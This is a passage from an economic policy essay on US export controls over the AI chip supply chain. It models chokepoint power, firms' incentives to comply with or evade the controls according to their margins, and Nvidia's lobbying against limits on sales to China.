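*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quantifies this kind of power by modeling a dominant country, or hegemon, that can threaten many business relationships at once. The target can refuse, and it complies only if obeying leaves it better off than the punishment would.

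Maggiori's lecture slides, *Geoeconomics* (2026), apply this condition to ASML. Washington demands that ASML stop selling to Chinese customers and threatens to impose the foreign direct product rule if it refuses. If giving up the Chinese sales would cost ASML €2 billion and falling under the rule would cost it €8 billion, ASML complies, and Washington could have demanded sacrifices worth up to €8 billion. That ceiling measures Washington's power over the company. It comes from ASML's dependence on American suppliers, not directly from ASML's own monopoly. The monopoly matters at the next link, where it determines how much a Chinese chipmaker loses.

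For that kind of loss Maggiori gives a simplified formula:

loss ∝ Ω × 1/(σ − 1) × −ln(1 − ω)

Ω is the share of spending that goes to the input, and ω is the share of supply that the hegemon controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch to something else. Maggiori's main calibration sets σ at 6 for most goods and 1.6 for financial services, so the middle term is 0.2 for most goods and 1.7 for financial services. With equal spending and equal control, losing the financial service would hurt about eight times as much as losing one of the other goods.

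The last term climbs steeply as control nears completion.

| Share of supply the hegemon controls | −ln(1 − ω) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

A rival that grows from 1% to 10% of the market halves the hegemon's power, while growing from 10% to 20% reduces it by much less. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude that an alternative with 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and so suffered less from the financial sanctions of 2022. Using the power also weakens it, because each threat gives the target a reason to build an alternative.

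In the formula, ω is the combined market share of companies in a country and its allies, so it can be much larger than any one company's share. SK hynix has a little over half of the HBM market, but its two rivals are also Korean or American, so the allied share is close to 100%. Nvidia supplies about 86% of the world's accelerators, but ω is lower for customers in China, where Huawei had 28% of the market in 2025, according to an estimate cited by the OECD. Even if American firms had supplied all the rest, ω would be 72% and the last term of the formula would be only 1.3.

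Governments already favour this supply chain as a means of economic pressure. Maggiori reports a study in which language models searched earnings calls and analyst reports for signs of such pressure. Of the export controls they found, the United States had imposed 63%, and 45% applied pressure through the semiconductor supply chain.

### Paying double or going without

Akimitsu argues that a cheap input can be very dangerous, even though the formula makes a loss proportional to what buyers spend on the input. By the same cost-share rule that applied to Nvidia's memory bill, a higher price for an input barely raises the cost of a product if the input is a tiny part of that cost. But a maker that can't get the input can't make the product at any price.

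The calculation below illustrates the scale using Nvidia's B200 accelerator, which costs about $6,400 to make. The memory figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other two are assumptions.

| Input | Cost per accelerator | Cost of the accelerator if the input's price doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | $9,300 | 45% |
| Use of EUV machines | $180 | $6,580 | 3% |
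| Gallium, a metal used in chips | $1 | $6,401 | 0.02% |

Nvidia would care about the first increase and could ignore the other two. But if any of the three inputs disappeared, it would lose the sale and $25,600 of gross profit. It would pay thousands of dollars for one dollar's worth of gallium rather than lose the sale.

σ reconciles Akimitsu's argument with Maggiori's formula. When σ is well above 1, buyers can substitute other inputs, so a small spending share means a small loss. As σ falls towards 1, the middle term grows without limit, and at 1 or below, the buyer can produce nothing without the input, however little it costs.

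σ changes over time. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and the price elsewhere rose sharply after it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Yet gallium is common as a trace element in aluminium ore. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and they could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up production when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, so gallium remains a chokepoint until somebody pays to restart production outside China and the plants are running.

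*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what determines the delay in replacing a supplier: switching costs, the time needed to approve a new part, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) applies similar reasoning to weapons, where a small trade flow can be vital if it contains a certified component with no near-term replacement. The delay is longest in the AI chain for EUV lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

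### Scoring the layers

The scores below are from the perspective of a US regulator trying to keep advanced compute from a particular buyer. They are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Layer | Few suppliers | No quick substitute | Countable units | Known buyers | US legal reach | Control that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial | Refuse or license machines and servicing |
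| Foundry | strong | strong | partial | partial | partial | Check who designed the chip and what it is |
| Packaging | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial | Count and report finished units |
| HBM | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial | License or refuse sales |
| Accelerators | strong | partial | strong | partial | strong | License sales, cap volumes, require reports |
| Servers | weak | weak | strong | weak | partial | Check customers and delivery addresses |
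| Cloud | weak | weak | strong | partial | partial | Check customers and cut off access |

Lithography, packaging and memory fall short only because the main suppliers are foreign. EUV machines are especially easy to track, since only about five chipmakers buy them. But restricting their sale takes effect slowly. A chipmaker that already owns the machines can keep using them, so refusing new ones limits future factories but does nothing about existing accelerators. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think other equipment could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

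A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed, but it may not know what a chip is for or, if a front company placed the order, who the real customer is. This is why BIS imposed a presumption on foundries in January 2025. Packaging is a better place to count accelerators, because nearly every advanced one passes through it, on behalf of a few chip designers.

Washington has stronger legal control over Nvidia than over any other supplier in the chain. That control is harder to enforce after the sale, because a buyer can resell a product that fits in a suitcase. Nvidia's products also have better substitutes than those further up the chain, although switching may require customers to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

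A server maker or cloud company achieves little by refusing a customer, who can easily switch to another supplier. These firms are more useful to a regulator for what they know about their customers. A server maker knows the delivery address, and a cloud company knows the account holder and has records of payment and use. A cloud company can also end a customer's access at once, whereas an accelerator is hard to recall once it has left the country.

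A supplier is useful to a regulator when customers it refuses have few alternatives, and high profit is an unreliable sign of this. SK hynix lost money in 2023 with the same two rivals in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as now, so a regulator guided by profit that year would have passed over one of the best chokepoints in the chain. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division keeps 42% of its sales as operating profit, but a customer it refuses can still go to Amazon, Google or a smaller firm. High profit and a lack of alternatives do often occur together, because customers without a substitute will usually pay more, though ASML shows how loose the link is.

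### Why antitrust law rarely reaches the most concentrated layers

Akimitsu points out that competition law, which seems the natural remedy for a market with one supplier, works best in the parts of the AI supply chain that need it least. American authorities can review a merger between cloud companies or model developers, but neither market is highly concentrated by the usual index of market concentration. They have far less power over a Dutch toolmaker, a Taiwanese foundry or Chinese gallium refiners.

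Regulators are limited by the scope of antitrust law as well as by jurisdiction. In the United States and Europe, that law blocks harmful mergers and punishes firms that abuse a dominant position. A firm breaks neither rule by being the only one to make a technology work, and courts cannot create a competitor to ASML.

Nvidia is an exception that Akimitsu plays down. It is an American company that dominates its market, and antitrust officials can take action against it. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later.

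A competition case can even strengthen a chokepoint. SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal operator, which wanted to use the network for its banking business. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT agreed to open its membership. More institutions joined, and, as Farrell and Newman recount, the world's banks came to depend on it more.

Export controls exploit concentration, so they can conflict with industrial policy, in which governments pay for new suppliers. *The Closing Window* urges governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspection. Akimitsu wants governments to build new capacity, mainly in minerals, because a dominant foreign supplier can cut its prices until any private newcomer fails.

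The conflict is smaller once we consider where the new plant will be. If Intel won a fifth of TSMC's orders, the foundry market would be less concentrated, but the share under American and allied control would stay the same, and the US government would have stronger legal authority. If a Chinese foundry won those orders, the allied share would fall to about 80%, and the last term of Maggiori's formula would fall to 1.6.

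### Depending on the firms for information

Regulators that control a few firms also rely on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls assume three abilities they don't provide: checking how a buyer uses the goods after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping banned customers from renting compute or combining many weaker chips. Much of the information needed for this is in company records.

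Public information is a poor substitute for a supplier's own records. In the map of the AI industry by Cen and colleagues, about 80% of the relationships came from only one document each, and private deals don't appear at all. Suppliers also have power over their customers because they decide who gets scarce capacity and which customers their software supports.

A sole supplier is also hard to punish. Cutting TSMC off from American tools would stop production of nearly all the accelerators that American AI companies use. This is consistent with the model of economic threats, in which a threat that harms the hegemon as much as the target isn't very believable.

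Clayton and colleagues found that Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less to China. The evidence comes from earnings calls and analyst reports, but a company breaking the rules would be unlikely to tell its investors.

Concentration makes it partly possible to check a supplier's reports, because several firms hold records of the same chip. Each B200 contains 192 gigabytes of HBM, so 100,000 of them need 19.2 million gigabytes. If Nvidia left 10,000 chips out of its reports, the memory makers' deliveries would exceed the declared need by 1.9 million gigabytes, and TSMC's packaging count would be 10,000 units higher than Nvidia's. An auditor would have to allow for scrap and stocks, and would need access to the records of Korean and Taiwanese companies. The comparison also stops working once the chip goes into a server, because the records are then spread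 across many server makers, resellers and cloud companies, some of which sell to one another.

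## How margins affect the choice to comply or resist

Regulators lose track of most accelerators once the chips go into servers, so they need sellers to turn forbidden buyers away. A firm that cares only about profit will refuse a forbidden sale if it would lose money on average. A high margin makes the sale more profitable but also gives the firm more future profit to lose.

### The fine by itself

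Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any lawful use of the same time and money. On this view offenders have ordinary motives but different costs and benefits. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, Becker's reasoning reduces to a short inequality. A forbidden sale pays if

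m × P > q × (F + V)

P is the price, m is the seller's margin, q is the chance that BIS catches the firm, F is the fine, and V is the future profit the firm would lose if caught. The relevant margin is the profit from one more sale, which is closer to gross margin than to operating margin because the firm has already paid for its research.

BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House budget office canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* attributes this to a lapse in government funding that left the office without the price data. Twice the value is the larger figure for any sale above about $187,000, which includes most orders for complete AI servers.

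If the only penalty is a fine of twice the sale price (2P), a sale breaks even when the chance of detection, q, is half the profit margin. A server maker with an 8% margin breaks even at a 4% chance of detection, while a chip designer with a 75% margin breaks even at 37.5%. Counting only the fine, the higher-margin firm therefore has the stronger incentive to resist, contrary to the common guess.

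The fixed sum applies to small sales. Selling a single $30,000 accelerator exposes the seller to a fine of more than twelve times its price, which lowers the two firms' break-even points to 0.6% and 6%. But BIS does not always ask for the maximum. Its guidelines tie the penalty to the transaction value and the circumstances, and if it settled for a fine equal to the sale price, the break-even points would be 8% and 75%.

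Congress may raise the maximum fine. Keith Self, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed a maximum of $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). That would halve the break-even points for large sales, to 2% and 18.75%. A House committee backed the bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. A Senate version with the same figures followed in June, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). BIS also wants higher fines. After it imposed what it considered the statutory maximum on Applied Materials, one of its officials, Peters, called the current fines insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

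Nobody outside BIS can estimate q with any confidence, and BIS knows only about the violations it finds. Becker showed that for a risk-neutral offender, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. This tempts governments to raise fines, which costs almost nothing, instead of hiring investigators. Becker also noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and showed that this is true only if offenders like risk. A firm close to bankruptcy may like risk, since its owners keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds and its lenders bear much of the loss if it fails.

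### Future profit as a deposit

A fine is often the smaller part of what a firm risks. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but a cheated buyer tells all the others, and the cheat can then sell only the lowest grade. At the ordinary competitive price, every seller still cheats, because honest trade earns nothing above cost, so sellers have nothing to lose by cheating.

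Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if the price is far enough above cost that the present value of the future profits a cheating firm would lose exceeds its one-time gain. A higher price also makes each dishonest sale more profitable, but Klein and Leffler show that, as the price rises, the value of future profits eventually grows faster than the gain from cheating, as long as the cheating firm doesn't expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the limit is 20 times the honest level of output.

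A high margin thus works like a deposit that the firm forfeits for misconduct. In export control, the government can take away those profits by ending the firm's right to trade. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days at a time without hearing the company first. After certain criminal convictions, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years. Other businesses may not take part in export transactions with a firm under such an order. At 5% interest, a ten-year ban on a firm that exports $100 million a year removes sales with a present value of about $772 million.

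Let k be the dollars of future legal sales at stake for each dollar of forbidden sales. The future profit at stake is then k × m × P, and the inequality gives a break-even chance of detection of m / (2 + k × m).

| Future legal sales at stake per dollar of forbidden sale | Break-even chance at an 8% margin | Break-even chance at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.0% | 37.5% |
| $10 | 2.9% | 7.9% |
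| $100 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Future profit narrows the gap between the two firms' break-even points but does not by itself reverse their order. If both risk the same multiple of the forbidden sale, the high-margin firm always has the higher break-even point, although by the bottom row the difference hardly matters. The order can reverse when the high-margin firm also risks more future sales. If a reseller stands to lose $10 of legal sales for each dollar of forbidden sales and a chip designer stands to lose $100, the reseller breaks even at 2.9% and the designer at 1.0%, so the thin-margin reseller is more easily tempted. For these two margins, the order reverses once the designer has about $22 more in legal sales at stake per dollar of forbidden sales than the reseller.

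Higher margins make a violation more attractive if q × k is below 1, where q is the chance of detection and k is the future sales at risk per dollar of forbidden sales. If q × k is above 1, higher margins make a violation less attractive, because the expected loss of future profit grows faster than the gain. At a 5% chance of detection, the threshold is $20 of future sales per dollar of forbidden sales. Whether more profitable firms comply more therefore depends largely on the size of their legal business relative to the illegal one.

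k is probably larger for the firms at the top of the chain. Klein and Leffler assume that a known cheat cannot reopen under a new name, and they stress investments that are worthless outside the firm. Both conditions fit ASML well but not a small reseller, whose owner can close one company and register another within days. A neocloud that owes most of its future earnings to lenders may also have little of its own to forfeit, even if its sales are large.

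The threat of a ban must also be believable, and it hardly is for a supplier as hard to replace as Nvidia or TSMC. If the designer in the example thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that BIS would ban it after detecting a violation, its effective stake falls from $100 to $10, its break-even point rises to 7.9%, and it is again more tempted than the reseller.

### The premium on a diverted sale

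A buyer who cannot get an accelerator legally may offer much more than the ordinary price assumed so far, and this premium can matter more to the seller's decision than its usual margin.

If a banned buyer will pay $450,000 for a server with a legal price of $300,000, a server maker that spends $276,000 on each machine earns a 39% margin on the sale instead of 8%. Counting only the fine, which rises to $900,000, its break-even chance of detection increases from 4% to 19%. For a firm that usually earns a 75% margin, the cost would be $75,000 and the break-even chance would rise only from 37.5% to 42%. The premium therefore raises the thin-margin firm's break-even chance almost fivefold but changes the other firm's only slightly.

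Becker's condition compares a crime with the lawful alternative, so the ordinary margin drops out of the calculation in a shortage. If every machine has a legal buyer waiting, selling one to a banned buyer means giving up a sale to a permitted one. Both firms then gain exactly $150,000 by diverting a machine, and both break even at 16.7%, regardless of their usual margins. This is probably the more realistic calculation for new chips at the end of 2026, with memory sold out and accelerators scarce.

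The incentive to resist also depends on who collects the $150,000. A front company may buy the server at the normal price and resell it, so that the server maker earns its usual 8% and the middleman takes the premium. The manufacturer then has little reason to cooperate knowingly, but it may have just as little reason to ask questions. The temptation is strongest for whoever makes the last sale before the goods reach the banned buyer.

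Fines do little to deter such a middleman. A company with $1 million in assets that diverts twenty of these servers earns $3 million and risks a fine of up to $18 million, which it cannot pay. Once the owners have withdrawn the profit, the deal is worthwhile even if detection is certain. Only penalties on the owners themselves change that. American law allows up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in criminal fines per violation, but foreign owners who stay out of reach of American courts can largely ignore these penalties.

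### The cost of checking customers

Most firms decide how carefully to check ordinary buyers, and never receive an open offer from a banned one. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, and BIS says these checks cover indirect ownership or control by persons in China and other restricted countries. The checks cost money on every sale, including legitimate ones.

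A profit-maximising firm decides whether to skip the checks by comparing the saving with the expected penalty, not with its total profit. If the checks cost 2% of sales, skipping them saves two cents per dollar of sales at any margin, even though they take a quarter of the profit of a firm with an 8% margin and only 2.7% of the profit of one with a 75% margin. That difference in profit share is the best argument for the common guess that thin margins lead to neglect.

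An example shows where the margin does matter. Assume that diverters place 2% of orders, that the checks identify all of these orders, and that BIS would catch 20% of any that got through. Each firm risks $10 of future legal sales for every dollar of forbidden sales.

| Cents per dollar of sales | 8% margin | 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the checks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Profit lost on refused orders | 0.2 | 1.5 |
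| Expected penalty avoided | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Net benefit of checking | −1.0 | +0.3 |

The thin-margin firm skips the checks. The high-margin firm carries them out, even though it loses much more by refusing customers, because checking protects its future profit. This result depends on the assumed numbers. If only 1% of orders came from diverters, neither firm would check. If BIS caught 40% of diverted orders instead of 20%, both would, though the thin-margin firm would gain only slightly from doing so.

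Real firms may also depart from this calculation because they run short of cash. A server maker that has to finance the parts for a large order might cut compliance staff even when the checks would pay for themselves over several years. An honest firm could also lose an order if its rivals skip the checks and charge 2% less. Stricter enforcement against those rivals would help the firm as much as lower costs would.

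Size also matters, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A compliance department that costs $10 million takes 2% of sales at a firm with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% at one with $10 billion. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning on regulatory documents to estimate what American rules cost companies between 1970 and 2018. As regulatory costs rose, sales, markups and profitability tended to fall at small firms and rise at large ones. The study covers significant regulations of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about export controls, but it suggests that a large server maker may cope better than its margin implies.

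Government advice can lower the fixed cost, particularly for firms without a specialist lawyer. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes a slowdown in U.S. government training and outreach alongside rising penalties, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes less engagement with industry and more emphasis on enforcement. In the model, higher fines raise the expected penalty while less guidance raises the cost of the checks, so the two partly offset each other for small firms.

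### When lobbying pays

A firm can also lobby to change the rule. Lobbying is legal, so the calculation doesn't include a chance of detection. Lobbying is profitable if the campaign costs less than d × m × S, where d is how much the campaign raises the chance of a favourable decision, m is the firm's profit margin, and S is the sales that depend on the rule.

Suppose a ban removes $5 billion of yearly sales and a campaign raises the odds of lifting it by one percentage point. Counting one year's sales, the campaign would be worth up to $37.5 million to a firm with a 75% margin and up to $4 million to a firm with an 8% margin. In this case, a higher margin only increases a firm's reason to fight the ban, because the firm loses more profit per dollar of lost sales.

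The number of firms sharing the benefit also matters. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. If twenty equal server makers share that $4 million, each gains $200,000. None would pay for a $2 million campaign alone, and each would rather let the others pay, even though the campaign would return twice its cost to the group. A chip designer that makes most of the sales in its market would receive most of the benefit, so it has reason to fund the campaign itself. George Stigler extended the argument to regulation in 1971, describing how industries seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, controls on substitute products and help in fixing prices. Customers seldom resist, because the cost to each is too small to be worth organising over.

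Profit also pays for political influence. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that market power increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need for it, since a firm with large profits has more to fear from a government that wants a share. The result can be a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which firms use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money. Some influence requires no spending, because officials may hope for a later job at the company. Zingales notes that such hopes depend on the company's staying power; during the financial crisis, for example, a future job at JP Morgan was a more credible prospect than one at Citigroup.

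The essay relies on historical cases rather than statistical tests. In its most striking case, the East India Company used loans to the Treasury, lobbying and bribes to extend a 15-year trade monopoly for more than two centuries. But the government had granted that monopoly, whereas Nvidia's position rests mainly on its chips and software. Still, fear of expropriation is a plausible motive for Nvidia after Washington asked for 15% of the proceeds from its H20 sales.

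Firms sometimes favor more regulation. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive, without the losses it would suffer in a price war. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to regulation. For example, if customer checks cost a large server maker 0.5% of sales and its smaller rivals 3%, and the market price rises by 2% as a result, then on a machine that sold for $100 and cost $92, the large firm's profit would rise from $8 to $9.50 while the small firms' would fall to $7. The large firm would therefore have reason to support the rule. For the same reason, an American toolmaker that cannot get a ban lifted may ask Washington to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose it on their own toolmakers.

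A shortage changes the gain from diversion and also weakens the motive to lobby, because a chip designer that can sell its whole output elsewhere loses little that year from a closed market. It may still lobby because it expects the shortage to end or fears that a competitor in that market will use the time to catch up.

### Four predictions

1. High-margin firms lobby hardest against rules that close a large market to them, and they spend more per dollar of lost sales than thin-margin firms do. Evidence against this would be server makers or resellers spending as much, relative to the sales they lost, as chip designers and toolmakers, or a chip designer staying quiet while a ban removed a large part of its profit.
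2. Thin-margin firms lobby less over bans and more over the cost of checks, mostly through trade associations, and the largest of them accept checks that burden smaller rivals. This would look wrong if thin-margin firms campaigned mainly against sales bans, or if large and small server makers took the same position on customer checks.
3. High-margin firms with a large legal business rarely make sales that they know to be forbidden, and their violations come mostly from disputed readings of the rules. Repeated, knowing diversion by such firms would count against this, especially if it continued after a fine.
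4. Thin-margin firms neglect customer checks more often, while deliberate diversion is concentrated among small sellers that collect the premium and have little legal trade to lose. The evidence would point the other way if chip designers missed warning signs as often as server makers, or if server makers with billions of dollars in legal sales organised much of the diversion.

Enforcement records are an imperfect test of the last two, because a violator that BIS never catches looks the same as a compliant firm. BIS may also investigate large American companies more readily than small foreign ones, which would make high-margin firms look less compliant than they are.

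Three other differences between firms could produce the same pattern even if margins had no effect. The first is China's share of sales. A toolmaker with a 50% margin and 5% of its sales in China has 2.5 cents of profit at stake there per dollar of total revenue, while a server maker with an 8% margin and 40% of its sales in China has 3.2 cents. The server maker may lobby harder despite its lower margin. The second is the firm's home government. A Dutch or Korean company can ask its own ministers to negotiate with Washington, which will not appear in American lobbying records. The third is size. Larger firms can spread the fixed cost of lobbyists and compliance staff over more revenue, and they have more future sales at stake.

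Comparing firms with similar margins but different sizes or Chinese sales would help separate these causes, but each layer of the chain has few firms. Changes within one company are sometimes more useful. SK hynix, for example, swung from losses to large profits between 2023 and 2026 under the same home government. If margins drive behaviour, its lobbying and its care over compliance should also have changed, although changes in its China business over the same period could explain any difference.

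## Who lobbied for and against the controls

Nvidia lobbied against the limits on its sales to China harder than any other company in the hardware chain. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each, a rate of $640,000 a year. A year later it was spending close to $1 million a quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Nvidia's in-house lobbyists reported $4.97 million for 2025. Some of Nvidia's largest customers lobbied for the limits, as did Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

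Two of the four predictions about margins are that high-margin firms will lobby hardest against sales bans and that thin-margin firms will leave most of their lobbying to trade associations.

### Spending beside profit

US law requires companies and trade bodies that employ lobbyists to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, as one total for all subjects. The reports miss much influence. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive's dinner with the president may not appear in the reports.

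The table compares these totals with each company's operating profit in its 2025 financial year, or the nearest one. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents American chip companies, and SEMI represents makers of chip equipment and materials worldwide.

| Organisation | Operating profit | Federal lobbying, all subjects | What it wanted on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $130 billion | $4.97 million | Permission to sell accelerators |
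| AMD | about $4 billion | – | The same as Nvidia |
| Intel | loss of about $2 billion | – | Lobbied on export controls and on subsidies |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | about $19 billion together | – | Equal limits on foreign rivals |
| ASML | about €11 billion | – | No further limits |
| Dell, Supermicro | about $7.5 billion together | – | No prominent position |
| Amazon, Microsoft | about $80 billion and $129 billion | roughly $10 million or more each | Priority for American buyers |
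| SIA | trade body | $1.8 million | Looser controls |
| SEMI | trade body | – | Controls only in step with allies |

The companies marked with a dash file the same reports, but press coverage of the chip fight does not give their totals, and a total alone would show little about lobbying on the controls. Intel's would combine lobbying on export controls with lobbying on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, since Legis1 describes the company as active on both.

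Nvidia spends little on lobbying for a company of its size, about $38 per million dollars of operating profit, compared with about $78 for Microsoft. But Microsoft also lobbies on antitrust, privacy and government contracts, and outsiders can't tell how much of its roughly $10 million went to lobbying on chips. The increase in Nvidia's spending, almost eightfold in a year when its business was already enormous, is better evidence than the level.

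### The $10.5 million effort

On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort to preserve the industry's sales to China. The effort came to nearly $10.5 million, much more than Nvidia's own figure. CBS said he did this partly by directing the lobbying of the SIA, where he has long sat on the board. A second-hand summary of the report by Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, adds that the SIA's $1.8 million was the most it had ever spent on lobbying in a year, and that Nvidia's lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34.

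Nvidia's $4.97 million and the SIA's $1.8 million account for only $6.8 million of the total, and Pritchard could not trace the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. It may come from other years or other organisations, or it may be a double count. A company with its own lobbyists has to include its payments to outside firms in its own total, so adding those firms' reports would count the same money twice. The safer figure is $6.8 million.

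Not all of this lobbying was about China. According to Legis1, Nvidia spent $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 lobbying on export controls, antitrust, the energy demands of data centres and AI regulation, while the SIA lobbied on federal research funding and supply chain security.

The most striking claims in the CBS story come from unnamed sources. Three of them said that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. A former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the association to fight the controls. These accounts may well be right, but readers cannot judge the sources' motives. Some on-the-record evidence supports them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, described the SIA as a very vocal advocate of looser controls, and in January 2025 the association publicly asked the Biden administration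 to leave its worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, to the next president.

Huang told House investigators under oath that Teter was responsible for Nvidia's export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority wrote that summary to press its case against Nvidia, so it is a partial account. If it is accurate, one executive oversaw the company's compliance with the rules while leading its campaign to change them. Nvidia is now looking for a separate chief compliance officer.

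### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

Nearly the whole industry, including Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, Oracle and Microsoft, objected to the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped that May. But Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. When Anthropic told the government that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and beside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales".

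In April the administration restricted the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. By July, Nvidia had assurances that the government would grant licences, which S&P Global describes as a reversal of policy. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. The government approved the sales in August.

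After winning over the White House, Nvidia had to deal with Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported in September that the bill's supporters had told Senate leaders it would relieve domestic shortages. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill therefore addressed a problem that did not exist.

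Nvidia's lobbying campaign was unusually aggressive for a chip company. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes how the company portrayed a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers", with as much as $50 billion of Chinese sales over the following year at stake. In October the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. That bill passes every year, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might fail on their own.

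Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final text in December, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a massive lobbying win. The win was smaller than it seemed because China had by then imposed its own bans on importing Nvidia hardware, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* pointed out. Opponents of chip sales to China were also preparing a replacement, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, to write the existing limits into law.

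Within days, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces that easing to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, where they discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. Nvidia's lobbying was therefore one cause among several, because Trump also wanted a trade truce with China and could offer a chip licence. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026.

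### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defence bill

Nvidia's licences now depended on an administration that could change its mind, and many in Congress wanted to limit its discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would write the limits on the most advanced chips into law and give Congress more oversight of Commerce Department licences. In July 2026 the Senate added the act to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

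The Chip Security Act would require chip tracking, and a related bill, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to tighten their own limits on selling and maintaining chipmaking equipment in China.

Mills, summarising reporting by Politico, writes that Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce officials in September to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Huang and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had attended the state dinner for Xi a week earlier. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had written to Trump on 22 September asking him to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table during Xi's visit.

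The White House did not entirely side with Nvidia. In late October, its officials gave congressional staff feedback on export control measures being considered for the annual bill, and The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* concluded that new controls might be under consideration again.

### Resignation, return and the December hearings

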